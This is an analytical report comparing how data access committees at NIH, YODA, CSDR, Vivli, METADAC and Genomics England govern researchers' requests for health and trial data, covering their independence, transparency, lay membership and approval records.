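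Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that the algorithm and a human committee agreed on all 51 requests in a comparison. This is a good result, but with so few requests the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 6%. They do not say how many of the requests the committee had refused. If it approved nearly all of them, a program that approved everything would have scored almost as well. Lawson, one of the paper's authors, works at the Broad Institute, so an independent test on requests that committees had found difficult would be more convincing.

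The usual argument for such software is that people cannot keep up with the requests. *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) calls the present system onerous, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues write that demand is exceeding what committees can review by hand. NIH's figures support this less than they once did. NIH expects nearly 4,500 requests a year, but committees approved an average of nearly 4,000 a year between 2007 and mid-2018 and must have received more than that, so the load has apparently not grown much since, if at all.

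The table of violations provides a better argument for software, but it also shows the limits of software. A committee once approved a request that did not fit the data use limitations, and a matching program might have caught the mistake. But in three other cases, somebody had swapped the labels on two data sets, so restricted data appeared open to general research. A program would have used the wrong labels just as the committees did. If an applicant described a heart disease study as cancer research, a program would also rely on that description. Rahimzadeh and colleagues claim "perfect accuracy" for software that applies agreed criteria, but this accuracy applies only to comparing terms, and people still have to choose the terms.

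NHGRI describes DUOS as semi-automated, with NIH's committees keeping oversight. Committee members elsewhere who were interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected full automation. One pointed out that community members sit on a committee partly to raise concerns that scientists might miss. NIH's committees have no community members. If software took over matching terms, the federal employees would have more time for questions about harm to groups, but they would still answer them without anyone from those groups.

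### Security rules since 2025

Since 25 January 2025, researchers with new or renewed access have had to keep dbGaP data on systems that meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information on computers outside the government. The researcher and the signing official must both attest that their systems, and any outside cloud service they use, comply.

Universities have found the standard demanding. UCSD's *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests* tells researchers in San Diego that the university cannot approve any request until their IT systems comply. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025), from a research institute in North Carolina, announced in October that the institute had been forced to pause access to dbGaP and similar archives. Nine months after the rule took effect, it was still adding some of the standard's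 110 controls. The pause suggests that at least one institution took the attestation seriously, though smaller universities may struggle to comply.

Institutions must now report a security breach or a violation to NIH within 24 hours of identifying it, and send a detailed written report within three business days. NIH may investigate for itself.

These rules make the researcher's computers safer, but copies of the data stay on them. In the 2017 comments, Haixu Tang of Indiana University suggested that researchers instead send their programs to a trusted server that held the data, and that someone check the results for leaks before releasing them. UK Biobank still lacked such an output check in April 2026. Some NIH-supported platforms let researchers analyse data in the cloud, but dbGaP's approved users can still download the data.

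In April 2025, NIH also closed its controlled-access archives to institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The committees cannot make exceptions for good projects. Because the ban is based on location, it excludes honest researchers at well-run hospitals in those countries and does not address careless laboratories elsewhere. It does protect against the risk that a foreign government could compel an institution to hand over data despite its researchers' promises, which a committee is badly placed to judge.

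NIH has described its other recent changes as partly a response to "national security directives". The changes include a new system for submitting requests, which was due to run alongside the old one for six months. Researchers at different institutions will be able to share one application instead of submitting one per institution, and projects with no changes will have a simpler renewal. Applicants will also be able to search for their signing official and IT director, which should prevent some of the most common mistakes. These plans do not change the committees' membership.

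Their workload may become more varied, because some NIH archives of non-genomic data now use dbGaP's request system. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* describes a separate committee for software developers who need access to an archive's data. The proposal of December 2025, on which NIH took comments until 18 March 2026, would also simplify the genomic data policy that the committees apply.

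## Trial data held by drug companies: YODA and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com

NIH and UK Biobank want outside researchers to use their data, but a drug company has reasons to refuse them access. Its trial records show how each patient fared on a product it sells, and an outsider who reanalyses them may find that the product works less well, or does more harm, than the company reported. The company could then lose sales or face lawsuits. If it judged every request itself, it could reject requests from its critics and give some other reason.

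In 2013 the industry's trade bodies in the United States and Europe published principles under which each company sets up a review board that includes scientists or health professionals from outside the company. *EFSPI/PSI working group on data sharing* (Sudlow, Branson and colleagues, 2016), a guide for applicants, distinguishes between boards inside the company, outside boards that the company picks and outside boards that a third party picks. The company should have the least influence when a third party picks the board. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project works this way, and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), a website that several companies share, adopted the same arrangement in 2015.

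### How YODA decides

Johnson & Johnson, the US health care company, has shared trial data through YODA since October 2014. Their agreement gives YODA the final say on every request and on the criteria for access. An AI developer could sign a similar agreement. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works. It is an inside account, written partly by YODA's leaders and by staff of Johnson & Johnson and of Medtronic, the device maker that was YODA's first partner.

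An applicant completes a training module and submits a proposal. Several clinical researchers from the project review it without seeing the applicant's name or funder. They ask whether the purpose is clear, the work would add to medical knowledge and the data can answer the question. They don't examine the statistics in detail. Johnson & Johnson now says the reviewers include outside clinical researchers and academics. Ross and colleagues don't mention any patient or lay reviewers.

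The company separately reviews the request, also without knowing who the applicant is. It checks whether the data are ready to share and include the variables the researcher needs, and whether the company is already doing a similar analysis. In one case, Johnson & Johnson reported that data from some cancer trials did not always include the reason patients failed screening, which the researcher wanted to study. The researcher went ahead anyway. The blinding makes it harder for a company to single out a known critic, though a specialist might guess who wrote the proposal.

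Johnson & Johnson cannot veto a request, but some applicants withdrew after the company checked and found that the data they needed were not available. Two withdrawn requests became joint projects with the company, so those researchers could pursue their questions but no longer worked independently of it.

Yale and the applicant's institution then sign a one-year data sharing agreement, which YODA can renew. The agreement includes the usual bans on identifying participants and passing on the data, and also bans using the data for commercial purposes or litigation. The ban on use in litigation also protects the company, because lawyers for injured patients cannot gather evidence through YODA. Researchers must report any notable safety finding to the company, which has a legal duty to tell regulators. They must publish their results, preferably in a peer-reviewed journal, and give YODA a summary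 even if no journal accepts the paper.

Researchers analyse Johnson & Johnson's data in a secure data environment. Early users found it hard to learn, and it sometimes closed and lost their work. They also had trouble bringing in other companies' data, which they needed to compare drugs. YODA lets some researchers work outside the environment if they can explain why they must and how they will protect the data.

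The companies, not the applicants, pay for all of this. Johnson & Johnson's representatives described the cost as considerable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2023), a US think tank.

YODA publishes every approved proposal in full, along with the reviewers' comments, the company's check and the eventual results. This is a more complete decision record than the NHS minutes, which omit outcomes, or UK Biobank's summaries, which omit reasons.

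### Medtronic's spinal implant

YODA began with a test of one company's claims. Medtronic sold recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 (rhBMP-2), a protein that surgeons implant to make bones in the spine grow together, so that they don't have to cut into the patient's hip for bone. Published reports of Medtronic's trials had described almost no harm, and by 2011 other surgeons were disputing those reports.

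That year Medtronic agreed to let outsiders analyse individual patient data from all its trials of the product, including the unpublished ones. YODA had to find two teams to work independently of each other. The trials had recorded their data in inconsistent formats, so Medtronic had to spend money preparing the files, and researchers had to recode some of them before combining the trials.

Both teams published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in June 2013. Mark Simmonds's team concluded that the protein made fusion more likely but reduced pain too little to matter to patients. It could not determine whether the protein raised the risk of cancer. Rongwei Fu's team found no proven advantage over a bone graft and possible serious harms, and reported that early journal articles had understated those harms. The teams had the same data but differed on whether the protein improved fusion, which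 is a good reason to commission two teams.

Other researchers could then apply for the data. Four did, all by January 2014, and YODA approved them all. They received password-protected files because YODA did not yet use a secure environment. Two projects led to papers in 2016, roughly two years or more after the researchers applied. The researchers on the other two ran out of time and certified that they had destroyed the data. With no new requests coming in, Medtronic stopped offering the data in the summer of 2015.

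The two analyses are strong evidence that delegation can produce results a company would not have chosen. Medtronic gave up control of the analysis, and neither team's findings supported the early reports that its product was nearly harmless. But Medtronic took part voluntarily, when the product was already being criticized. A company whose trials nobody had questioned would have had less reason to agree, and YODA could not have forced it to take part.

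Requests to check earlier results have remained a minority at YODA. Of the first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data, 24 were at least partly to validate published findings. One early paper repeated the analysis of SMART-AF, a heart trial.

### The panel at CSDR

The drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) set up CSDR in May 2013 and appointed its first review panel. Mayo-Wilson, Doshi and Dickersin (2015), in *Are manufacturers sharing data as promised?*, compared the panel members' declarations on the website with those in a 2014 journal article. On the website, one member listed no financial interests and another left out consulting fees from GSK. In the article, every member reported either fees or indirect support from GSK. An applicant who relied on the website would have been misled, though this doesn't prove that any decision was biased.

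The Wellcome Trust took over as the panel's secretariat in February 2015 and appointed five new members. Wellcome's *New independent review panel for clinical data sharing website appointed* described the charity and the panel as "completely separate" from the companies. Wellcome became less separate in 2018, when it and three other research funders joined CSDR to list trials they had paid for, though it still had no drug to protect.

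CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) provides for a chair and three members, who between them cover statistics, clinical trials, ethics and a lay perspective. Outside specialists can join them for particular diseases. The charter gives the companies no part in appointing the panel, but does not specify who appoints it. An independent consultant now acts as secretariat. CSDR's web page *Independent Review Panel*, last updated in March 2024, names her as Georgina Humphreys, who previously did the job at Wellcome. The public member, Alan Chant, also sits on several other research bodies.

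The companies pay the members for each review and must disclose the payments. Anaqua, a software company, signs the members' contracts on the companies' behalf. Its subsidiary ideaPoint built the website and appointed the chair of CSDR's steering committee in 2016 (CSDR, *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics*, 2020, and older notices on the same page). The companies cannot influence members or overturn the panel's decisions. If members disagree, the panel's chair decides. A rejected applicant cannot appeal but can often resubmit.

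Kochhar, Knoppers and colleagues (2019), who all belong to the CSDR panel or its secretariat, write in *Clinical trial data sharing* that the panel approves requests unless it has a significant reason not to. The most common reasons for rejection were unclear or unsuitable statistics, overly technical lay summaries, and missing information. Unlike YODA, CSDR requires every team to include a statistician. This prevents some bad analyses, but it also favours applicants at well-funded institutions.

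### What the companies check first

A request reaches CSDR's panel only after the companies have checked it. According to CSDR's *Review of Requests*, they generally ask whether:

- the research fits the participants' consent;
- the data exist and the secure system can handle the analysis;
- the research competes with the company's own plans to publish;
- in exceptional cases, and for some companies only, it creates a conflict of interest or a competitive risk.

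The consent check is similar to NIH's test and can be strict. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* examined 13 companies' terms and found that 10 of the companies warned that consent might limit new research to the medicine or disease in the original trial.

The last two checks protect the company. A proposal to test a drug's advertised benefit may well overlap with a paper the company plans to write. CSDR publishes the reasons for refusals, and its list includes two proposals that were refused because they competed with the publication plans of Boehringer Ingelheim, a German drug company.

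Kochhar and colleagues reported in 2019 that no company had ever used the veto for conflict of interest or competitive risk. By April 2024, CSDR's *Metrics* counted only two proposals out of 757 stopped on those grounds. The charter requires a company that uses the veto to publish its justification. But researchers who read the terms may have chosen not to submit proposals that a company was likely to block.

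After the panel approves a request, the companies send out the data sharing agreement, prepare the data and choose how to provide access. SAS, the software company that provides CSDR's analysis system, said in 2019 slides that signing the agreement was the biggest cause of delay, because universities kept asking for changes to the companies' standard text.

### Requests, refusals and papers

The most detailed figures for the two schemes cover different periods.

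| | YODA, Johnson & Johnson trials, to August 2018 | CSDR, to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 100 | 757 |
| Approved | 90 | 484 |
| Refused | None | 91 by the panel, including those told to resubmit; 26 at earlier checks |
| Withdrawn or abandoned before access | 8 | 218 |
| Data made available | 82 | 374 |
| Projects with a published paper | 11 | 129 |

CSDR's panel approved 84% of the requests it decided. YODA had refused none of its 100 requests, although it sent 36 back for revision. A committee that never refused a request for NHS records would be worrying, but with company trial data the greater danger is that the company withholds it. The high approval rates suggest that the reviewers were not refusing requests on the companies' behalf.

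At CSDR, applicants who withdrew or stopped replying before they got any data outnumbered those who were rejected by almost two to one. Some had presumably found other data or lost their funding, but delay must have contributed too. Kochhar and colleagues found a median of 190 days from submission to access. CSDR later reported that the average had fallen from 200 days in 2018 to 139 in 2019. For proposals submitted in 2021, the panel's review took one month on average and the checks before it took two. The average time to access was five and a half months, based on only four cases. At YODA, researchers waited a median of 15 days just to learn whether an unlisted trial was available.

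Access often did not lead to a publication. By early 2019, 54 of the teams given access by CSDR had never logged in. At YODA, 19 of the first 82 projects stopped early because the researchers were too busy or lacked the statistical skill. YODA has since begun checking each year whether researchers are still using the data. In Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025), an interview with one of YODA's leaders and a Johnson & Johnson manager, the manager put the totals at 431 approved proposals and 157 publications by January 2025. That is slightly more than one publication for every three approvals, and CSDR's rate is about the same for projects that received their data.

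### Who chooses the trials

A panel can only rule on data that a company has agreed to share. Researchers who want a trial that CSDR doesn't list have to ask the company, and the panel has no say in the answer. By September 2022, researchers had made requests for 1,791 unlisted studies. CSDR's figures for each company add up to 1,034 refusals (58%) and 726 agreements. GSK agreed to 216 of 303 requests, while Astellas agreed to 10 of 99 and Eisai to 6 of 67.

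Most of these refusals followed general rules. Novartis, for example, excluded 106 first-stage safety studies and 75 that were still running, and simply "declined to share" two. But the companies write the rules, and the effect is clearest for trials that regulators relied on. *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* audited 203 trials behind US approvals of cancer drugs over about ten years and found that outsiders could request patient data from only 91. The 203 trials came from many companies, including some outside both schemes.

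YODA has a better answer to this criticism than CSDR. Johnson & Johnson agreed to include older trials, whereas many companies share only those completed after a certain date. YODA also lists the trials that researchers have asked for but cannot have, and gives the reasons. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 unlisted trials, and 124 of them could be made available. The most common obstacles were that a trial was unfinished or recent, that it fell outside the agreement, or that regulators had not yet approved the product. For 11 trials, a business partner of Johnson & Johnson had refused consent. If a trial falls outside the agreement, the researcher can send YODA an abstract explaining why the research matters, though only one had done so.

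Ross and colleagues also defend starting with a short list. Johnson & Johnson prepares many data sets only on request, and researchers had used 68% of the trials on YODA's list, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepare everything in advance. This is a sensible way to save money, but it means that the company helped choose which trials researchers would notice first.

Both schemes also depend on the companies' money. YODA defends its independence by saying that it has full authority over decisions and publishes enough for outsiders to check. CSDR points to the separation between its panel and the companies. These are fair answers about individual requests, and the approval rates support them, but they don't address the companies' power to leave. Companies have removed trials from CSDR when they left, so a panel that displeased companies too much could keep all its formal powers but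 have fewer and fewer trials to rule on. Ross and colleagues suggest that research grants might one day cover part of the cost, but doubt that there is enough grant money.

Some companies had feared that rivals would exploit the data or that researchers would use them to disprove trial results. Kochhar and colleagues, the panel's members, call these fears "unfounded". This may persuade more companies to join, but it is less encouraging for anyone who hoped the scheme would expose false claims. The trials may all have been sound, but only some researchers tried to check them, and they could check only the trials that companies had listed.

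### The move to Vivli

YODA still handles Johnson & Johnson's data. According to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, it now offers data from more than 500 trials from Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue, which took over Johnson & Johnson's consumer products. A new secure environment has removed the early limit on how many researchers could work at once.

Drug companies are increasingly using Vivli, a non-profit platform that opened in 2018, instead of or alongside CSDR. GSK founded CSDR in 2013 but, according to its *Our Commitment to Data Sharing* (2025), has directed all new requests to Vivli since 2023. Bayer and Astellas also take requests or enquiries through Vivli, and Novartis lists trials on both platforms. CSDR still listed 3,072 studies in April 2024, down from 3,374 in 2019.

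Some of the reviewers have moved with the companies to Vivli, whose *Independent Review Panel* has the same chair, secretariat and public member as CSDR's. But under Vivli's *IRP Charter* (2025), the panel reviews requests only for companies that choose to use it. Companies have also kept their own exceptions. GSK will not provide data where it sees an actual or potential competitive risk, and Vivli's *Our Members* records that Astellas may refuse on the same ground in exceptional circumstances.

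Vivli has received 2,233 requests, about three times CSDR's total, and approved 1,054. At Vivli too, far more requests were withdrawn (865) than denied (281).

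## Participants and lay people as committee members: METADAC and Genomics England

NIH's committees have no lay members. CSDR's charter calls for a lay perspective on its panel, which someone can bring without having taken part in a trial. Some other bodies reserve seats for people who have given their own data to research. Two British examples are METADAC, which until 2020 decided who could use data from several long-running studies, and Genomics England, which holds the genomes of NHS patients and research volunteers.

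### Three kinds of lay member

"Lay representation" can mean having a member of the public, a patient with the condition under study, or a participant whose own data is in the dataset on the committee. Suppose a company wants to use a study's records to predict which people with depression will stop working. A member of the public might ask who would benefit. A patient with depression might see how an employer could misuse the results. A participant might remember what the study told its volunteers about companies, and object that it never mentioned this kind of use.

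One person can be all three, but the groups may want different things. Murtagh, Blell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Better governance, better access* that many patients with rare diseases campaign for more sharing of genomic data. A healthy volunteer has less to gain and may care more about privacy. Iqbal, Moniz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Exploring the implementation of a data trust committee* that patients often look for direct benefits to people receiving care, while members of the public can speak about benefits to society. At the London hospital they studied, it was unclear whether anyone had told the committee's members which of these views to give.

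### Who sat on METADAC

According to the University of Bristol, METADAC began on 1 May 2015 as a single committee for several UK cohort studies, which follow the same people for decades. Its name stands for "Managing Ethico-social, Technical and Administrative issues in Data ACcess". The Medical Research Council, the Wellcome Trust and the Economic and Social Research Council funded it. It came to cover seven studies, including one of people born in a single week of 1958, and heard appeals for an eighth.

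The committee dealt only with the more sensitive requests, such as those for blood samples or for genetic data linked to facts about people's lives. Researchers could get simpler survey data by registering online.

METADAC listed 11 members in about 2019: four social scientists, two biomedical scientists, two specialists in law and ethics, one clinician and two "study-facing" members, who had taken part in long-term studies. At least one study-facing member had to be present for a quorum (Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods, 2021, *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*). NHS England's Advisory Group for Data has no such rule, and it met without a lay member in June 2026.

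The study-facing members came from studies outside METADAC's control. This avoided conflicts of interest and the assumption that two people directly represented everyone in the studies. They knew what it was like to be a participant, but none of the data they ruled on were their own. During the pilot phase they had research careers in the social sciences, so it is debatable whether they were lay members. The 2019 list gives no affiliation for one of the two.

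### How METADAC decided

A request had to meet all ten of the criteria in METADAC's *Managing Ethico-social, Technical and Administrative issues in Data ACcess*. Most resemble other committees' tests, such as whether the work fits the consent. Three criteria depended more on the participants' point of view:

- The topic had to fall within the study's remit "as understood by participants".
- There had to be no substantive risk of upsetting participants or making them less willing to continue.
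- The applicant had to supply a good summary in plain language.

METADAC did not judge the quality of the science unless the applicant wanted samples.

A technical team looked for problems before each meeting. The committee then discussed every application and decided by consensus whether to approve it, ask for more information or revisions, or reject it. According to METADAC's *Supporting Equitable and Responsible Access* (2020), a collection of its posts, the committee assessed 30 to 40 applications a year in about eight meetings. Most meetings were 90-minute teleconferences, which allowed about 20 minutes for each application.

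Representatives of the studies and the funders attended as observers and joined the discussion. The 2019 list has 33 names, including these observers, the technical team and the secretariat. Two participants would need a good chair to be heard in a call that large.

METADAC published its criteria, its guidance and a list of approved projects. For each project, the list gave a plain-language summary, the funder and the date of the decision. Like UK Biobank, METADAC did not publish the reasons for its decisions.

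### A request to study genes and cognition

The 1958 study restricts research on the genetics of intelligence, sexuality and criminality, topics that could stigmatise families or ethnic groups. The restriction comes from the training of the nurses who collected participants' samples, not from the information participants received when they consented. An earlier committee decided that the nurses might have told at least some participants about the restriction, and METADAC kept to that decision.

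On 2 June 2015 METADAC considered two projects that would use the 1958 data, both with Elina Hyppönen as lead applicant. One was on growth and physical health. The other was on how genes and lifestyle affect cognition, behaviour and mental health, which came close to the restricted topic of intelligence. METADAC sent its decision letter on the first project after three weeks, but took 17 weeks over the second. It eventually approved both.

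METADAC did not publish its members' views on the second project, but Murtagh and colleagues describe what each kind of member generally looked for, so one can infer where they likely differed.

| Member | Usual concern | Likely question about this project |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical scientist | Whether the researchers need the variables they request | Which test scores do they need to study mental health? |
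| Specialist in law or ethics | Consent and participants' rights | Does a restriction bind the study if it is missing from the consent papers? |
| Social scientist | Simplistic or paternalistic assumptions | Does the plan treat a low score as a defect in the person? |
| Clinician | Serious, treatable genetic illness | Could the work reveal a risk that a participant should know about? |
| Study-facing member | Participants' reasonable expectations | How would someone born in 1958 feel on reading about this in a newspaper? |

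The hardest disagreement would be over whether a promise the nurses may have made should outweigh the consent papers. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the papers allow the project. A study-facing member could reply that a participant who heard the promise from a nurse would feel deceived, whatever the papers say. The second argument is stronger if the project is about intelligence, because the study caused the expectation, and weaker if the researchers only want to know, say, why some people's memory declines with age.

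The topic may not explain the delay, however. In July 2015 the committee took just over two weeks to approve another team's project on genes and cognitive performance in the same cohort. It was about as quick with a project on inherited risk of alcohol dependence and divorce, which could also stigmatise people. METADAC may have needed a clearer plan from Hyppönen's team, or it may have been slow in its second month.

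Consent-matching software like that tried by NIH's committees would not have found this problem, because the restriction was never in the consent form. Murtagh and colleagues cite such cases to argue that people have to make the more sensitive decisions.

### Why METADAC closed

METADAC closed in December 2020 because its funding ended, although applications and approvals had grown two and a half times in its first two years. The studies took back control of access, and the birth cohorts now have their own committee.

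This defeated one of METADAC's main purposes. Its leaders shared Shabani and colleagues' worry that researchers may withhold their own study's data from rivals. They also credited the shared committee with widening access to Understanding Society, a study of UK households. The study's managers had restricted foreign researchers' access to genetic data, but changed the policy after seeing that other studies under METADAC had no such limit. Separate committees can also learn from each other, but they have fewer chances to notice that their rules differ.

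### Genomics England's Participant Panel

Genomics England keeps its data in the National Genomic Research Library. Its Access Review Committee considers requests from academics, clinicians and companies. The committee includes participants, who come from a larger Participant Panel, and specialists in genomics, data access and security.

Only people with a direct link to the data can join the panel. GA4GH's *When a newsletter is more than a newsletter*, a guest post from Genomics England, gives the rule as "If your genome is in it, you can be on it". A parent or carer also qualifies if they took part in the conversation about consent for an immediate relative's data. The rule disappointed some groups that had hoped to speak for participants.

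Genomics England's *Participant Panel Terms of Reference*, in force since June 2026, set out the arrangements:

- **Size and appointment.** The panel has up to about 25 members. They answer an open call, and the panel's chair and a Genomics England director choose them. The board appoints the chair and two vice-chairs after a competition.
- **Seats on the access committee.** When a seat falls vacant, the panel's chair asks for volunteers and nominates one or more of them. The access committee's chair confirms the appointment.
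- **Training.** New members have an induction and may attend knowledge-sharing sessions with staff. The terms do not require a course in reviewing data requests.
- **Pay.** Genomics England pays members monthly through its payroll, under a separate policy. It expects about eight days' work a year and allows up to 14.
- **Term.** Members serve three years and may get up to three more.

METADAC's study-facing members had no personal stake in the data, but members of Genomics England's panel qualify by having one. They have a strong reason to notice careless use of the data because it is their own. They may also want more research than other participants do, since many hope for a diagnosis or treatment for themselves or a child. The panel's remit includes pressing for diagnoses and findings for participants.

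The panel has to hold Genomics England to account but is not very independent of the organisation. Genomics England staff provide the secretariat, and no formal meeting may take place without them. Members must act in line with the organisation's "vision and mission". A member who withdraws their data may lose their seat, unless the chair and the director agree otherwise. A member who came to believe that the library was unsafe would therefore have to leave their genome in it or risk losing their seat.

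### Whether participants decide

Genomics England describes the Access Review Committee in two ways. On its recruitment page, it promises "independent decision-making", which suggests that the committee itself decides. The panel's terms of reference list the committee among the advisory committees that report to the board. An applicant may see no difference if the board always accepts the committee's view, but the difference would matter in a dispute over a valuable commercial partner.

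The recruitment page describes participants as members of the committee but doesn't mention votes. The panel tries to reach consensus. If it can't, the chair decides after consulting the vice-chairs and the secretariat, and the minutes record minority views. Genomics England publishes only a summary of these quarterly meetings.

Participants on the access committee can raise concerns outside it by reporting them to the panel, whose chair can take them to the board. A lone lay member on another committee has nobody to report concerns to.

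### What lay members change

Three small British studies looked at how lay members work on data committees, and people involved in the committees wrote two of them.

In Murtagh and colleagues' study of METADAC, a researcher observed 16 committee meetings and four workshops between June 2016 and October 2017, and interviewed 18 insiders and nine of the 31 applicants invited. Murtagh and colleagues report that study-facing members led the committee to different decisions. A member's sense of unease could prompt closer scrutiny of an application, and members discussed how the press might sensationalise the results. But the paper gives no example or count of decisions that changed. METADAC's chair led the study, and one of the study-facing members was a co-author.

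There is better evidence that lay members affected what the public could read. Study-facing members assessed every plain-language summary, and a poor description of the research was the most common reason for sending an application back.

An earlier observational study of the committee that METADAC replaced found that members repeatedly guessed what participants would think of a request, with no participants there to tell them. Committees make these guesses anyway, which is a good argument for giving participants a seat.

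In 2023, Iqbal and colleagues interviewed eight members of the London hospital's committee, three staff who helped to run it and two researchers who had applied to it. Patients and hospital staff on the committee together approve or decline requests for anonymous records. A patient member said that patients thought of questions the others would not ask. Members wanted to know who would own the data and any intellectual property, particularly when a private company was involved. They believed that their comments improved applications. One of the researchers found the process slow, while the other praised it as quick and clear.

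*A public panel reviews applications and questions applicants* (Campbell, Whitehorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-member panel at UK LLC, which gives researchers access to linked data from long-term studies. The panel had reviewed 28 applications by then. Researchers present their plans online and answer the panel's questions, and the panel checks their lay summaries and how they have involved the public. In a review after six months, all the members said they felt valued and able to challenge researchers. This is an encouraging sign about the panel's atmosphere, but it doesn't show whether the panel changed anything.

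None of the three studies measured how often lay members changed a decision. A committee could easily measure this by recording the experts' provisional decision before the lay members speak and comparing it with the final one.

### Lay members beside experts

Patients at the London hospital felt that they lacked medical knowledge and were glad to have clinicians explain the terms. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that lay members should not have to judge technical quality, and that training should prepare them for ethical questions. This division of work is sensible, but some ethical questions depend on technical facts, such as whether a set of variables could identify someone, and lay members have to trust the experts on those facts.

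METADAC tried to narrow the gap with preparatory meetings for new members, which study-facing members could continue for as long as they liked. It also held informal sessions after each meeting to explain anything they had not understood. Lay members of other kinds of committee face a similar problem. *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection*, an ethnographic study of lay members who help write clinical guidelines for NICE, a body that advises the NHS, found obstacles to their input and ways around them.

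### Tokenism, unrepresentative members and professionals

Milne and colleagues warn that participants' seats can become a "tokenistic quick fix" if nobody defines how the members are chosen and what they do. Two seats out of 11 could easily be such a fix, but METADAC's quorum rule and its criteria on participants' expectations gave its two members more weight than their number suggests, because a request could fail on the points they knew most about. Other bodies have given participants or lay people a larger role. Participants make up half of the ethics committee at ALSPAC, the Bristol birth study. *Practical considerations in improving research through public involvement* describes a research bank in Exeter that began with two "nominal lay members" and later sought lay approval before releasing samples and data.

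Critics also object that the members are not typical, that nobody elected them, and that two people cannot speak for tens of thousands. METADAC conceded this and claimed only that its members brought the experience of being a participant. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address whose experience is missing. According to Genomics England's guest post, the Genomics England panel was not yet ethnically diverse enough. Genomics England pays its members and lets them join meetings online, which should help people with jobs or caring duties take part. METADAC offered its expert members expenses but no fee, which is easier to accept on a university salary.

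Another remedy is to support the lay members with a larger group. UK LLC has planned a panel of 15 to 20 citizens from varied backgrounds, who would train before reviewing its access process. The public seems to want a role like this. In the survey *Patients’ and Publics’ Preferences for Data-Intensive Health Research Governance*, 61% of the 921 people who answered the question thought it fairly or extremely important for patients and the public to help evaluate data requests. More of them, 72%, wanted a say in how studies handle consent and information, so participants may care more about a study's rules than about individual requests.

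The third objection is that lay members become professionals. Some are nearly professionals when they join, like METADAC's two social scientists. *Setting up a Governance Framework for Secondary Use of Routine Health Data* describes a Dutch registry of nursing home records that gave the residents' seat to a patient organisation and required every committee member to be familiar with scientific research, a requirement few residents could have met.

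Experience can also change how members see the data holder. One member of the London committee had worried about what happened to patients' data, and felt reassured after seeing the process, perhaps rightly. But a committee needs some members who still find requests surprising, because most participants will never see how it works. METADAC's leaders valued experience more, and reported that study-facing members contributed more as they learned. Genomics England limits ordinary members to six years, which gives them time to learn the job and still brings in newcomers, though someone who becomes chair late in a second term can stay for up to nine.

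## What the committees share, where they differ and how well they work

On the five questions, the eight committees compare as follows.

| Committee | Who sits on it | Who appoints and pays | Decides or advises | What the public can see | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGARD, NHS Digital, 2017–2023 | Outside specialists and lay members | NHS Digital did both | Advised | Minutes with reasons but not outcomes; a register of data uses | NHS Digital audited recipients |
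| Advisory Group for Data, NHS England | Eight or nine independent members, two of them lay, and three staff | NHS England does both | Advises | Minutes with reasons but not outcomes; a register of data uses | NHS England audits recipients and asks for yearly reports |
| Access Committee, UK Biobank | Directors of the charity and up to four outsiders | The charity's board appoints | Decides hard cases; staff approve the rest | A summary of each approved project; no reasons or refusals | Researchers file yearly reports; UK Biobank can ban institutions |
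| dbGaP committees, NIH | Federal employees only | NIH, their employer | Decide | Approved projects; a table of violations up to 2018 | Yearly renewal; institutions report their own breaches |
| YODA, for Johnson & Johnson | Clinical researchers | Yale's project picks reviewers; the company pays | Decides | Proposals, reviewers' comments and results | One-year contract; analysis mostly in a secure data environment |
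| CSDR panel | Experts in statistics, trials and ethics, and a public member | Companies pay; the charter gives them no part in appointing | Decides, after companies' checks | Totals, and reasons for refusals | Companies set the contract and the form of access |
| METADAC, until 2020 | Eleven members, two of them study participants | Three research funders paid for it | Decided | Approved projects, without reasons | Since 2020, a matter for the studies |
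| Access Review Committee, Genomics England | Participants and specialists | Genomics England pays participants; their panel's chair nominates them | Unclear | Summaries of the participants' own panel meetings | Analysis in a secure data environment |

Committees with less power tend to explain their reasoning more fully. Publicity matters more to committees that only advise, such as the two NHS groups, because public advice is harder to ignore. YODA is an exception. It makes the decisions itself but still publishes nearly everything, because it has to persuade outsiders that a drug company is not steering it.

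### Four kinds of independence

*From the principles of genomic data sharing* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) describes data access committees as usually "independent commissions, rather than individual researchers". NIH's committees, which are made up of NIH employees, could meet that description, so it helps to ask separately about members' employment, appointment and pay, the committee's agenda, and the outcome of its reviews.

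All of IGARD's members worked outside NHS Digital, while all of NIH's committee members work for the US government. NIH has little choice about this because, according to *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, the law allows only federal employees to govern a repository inside a federal agency. The paper adds that this affects where people now locate new repositories if they want the public involved.

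External members may still depend on the data holder for their appointments and fees, as IGARD's did. At CSDR, the companies pay the panel but have no stated part in choosing it. METADAC was more independent of the data holders because its money came from research funders instead of the studies whose data it controlled. However, it depended on those funders and closed when their funding ended.

A committee controls its agenda if it chooses which requests it sees. IGARD did not, and in its last years roughly two-thirds of requests bypassed it through precedents. UK Biobank's committee and CSDR's panel do not control their agendas either. NIH's committees have no outside members but review every request for the data in their care. METADAC also discussed every application within its remit.

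The last kind of independence depends on whether the data holder can go ahead despite the committee's objection. NHS England can, but Johnson & Johnson cannot. At NIH the committee's decision stands, but its members are NIH staff, so it restrains individual officials more than it restrains the agency. Genomics England is harder to place. *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2*, a genetics paper that used its data, describes project approval as "under participant-led governance". The committee's terms of reference don't support a claim that strong, because they list the committee as advisory.

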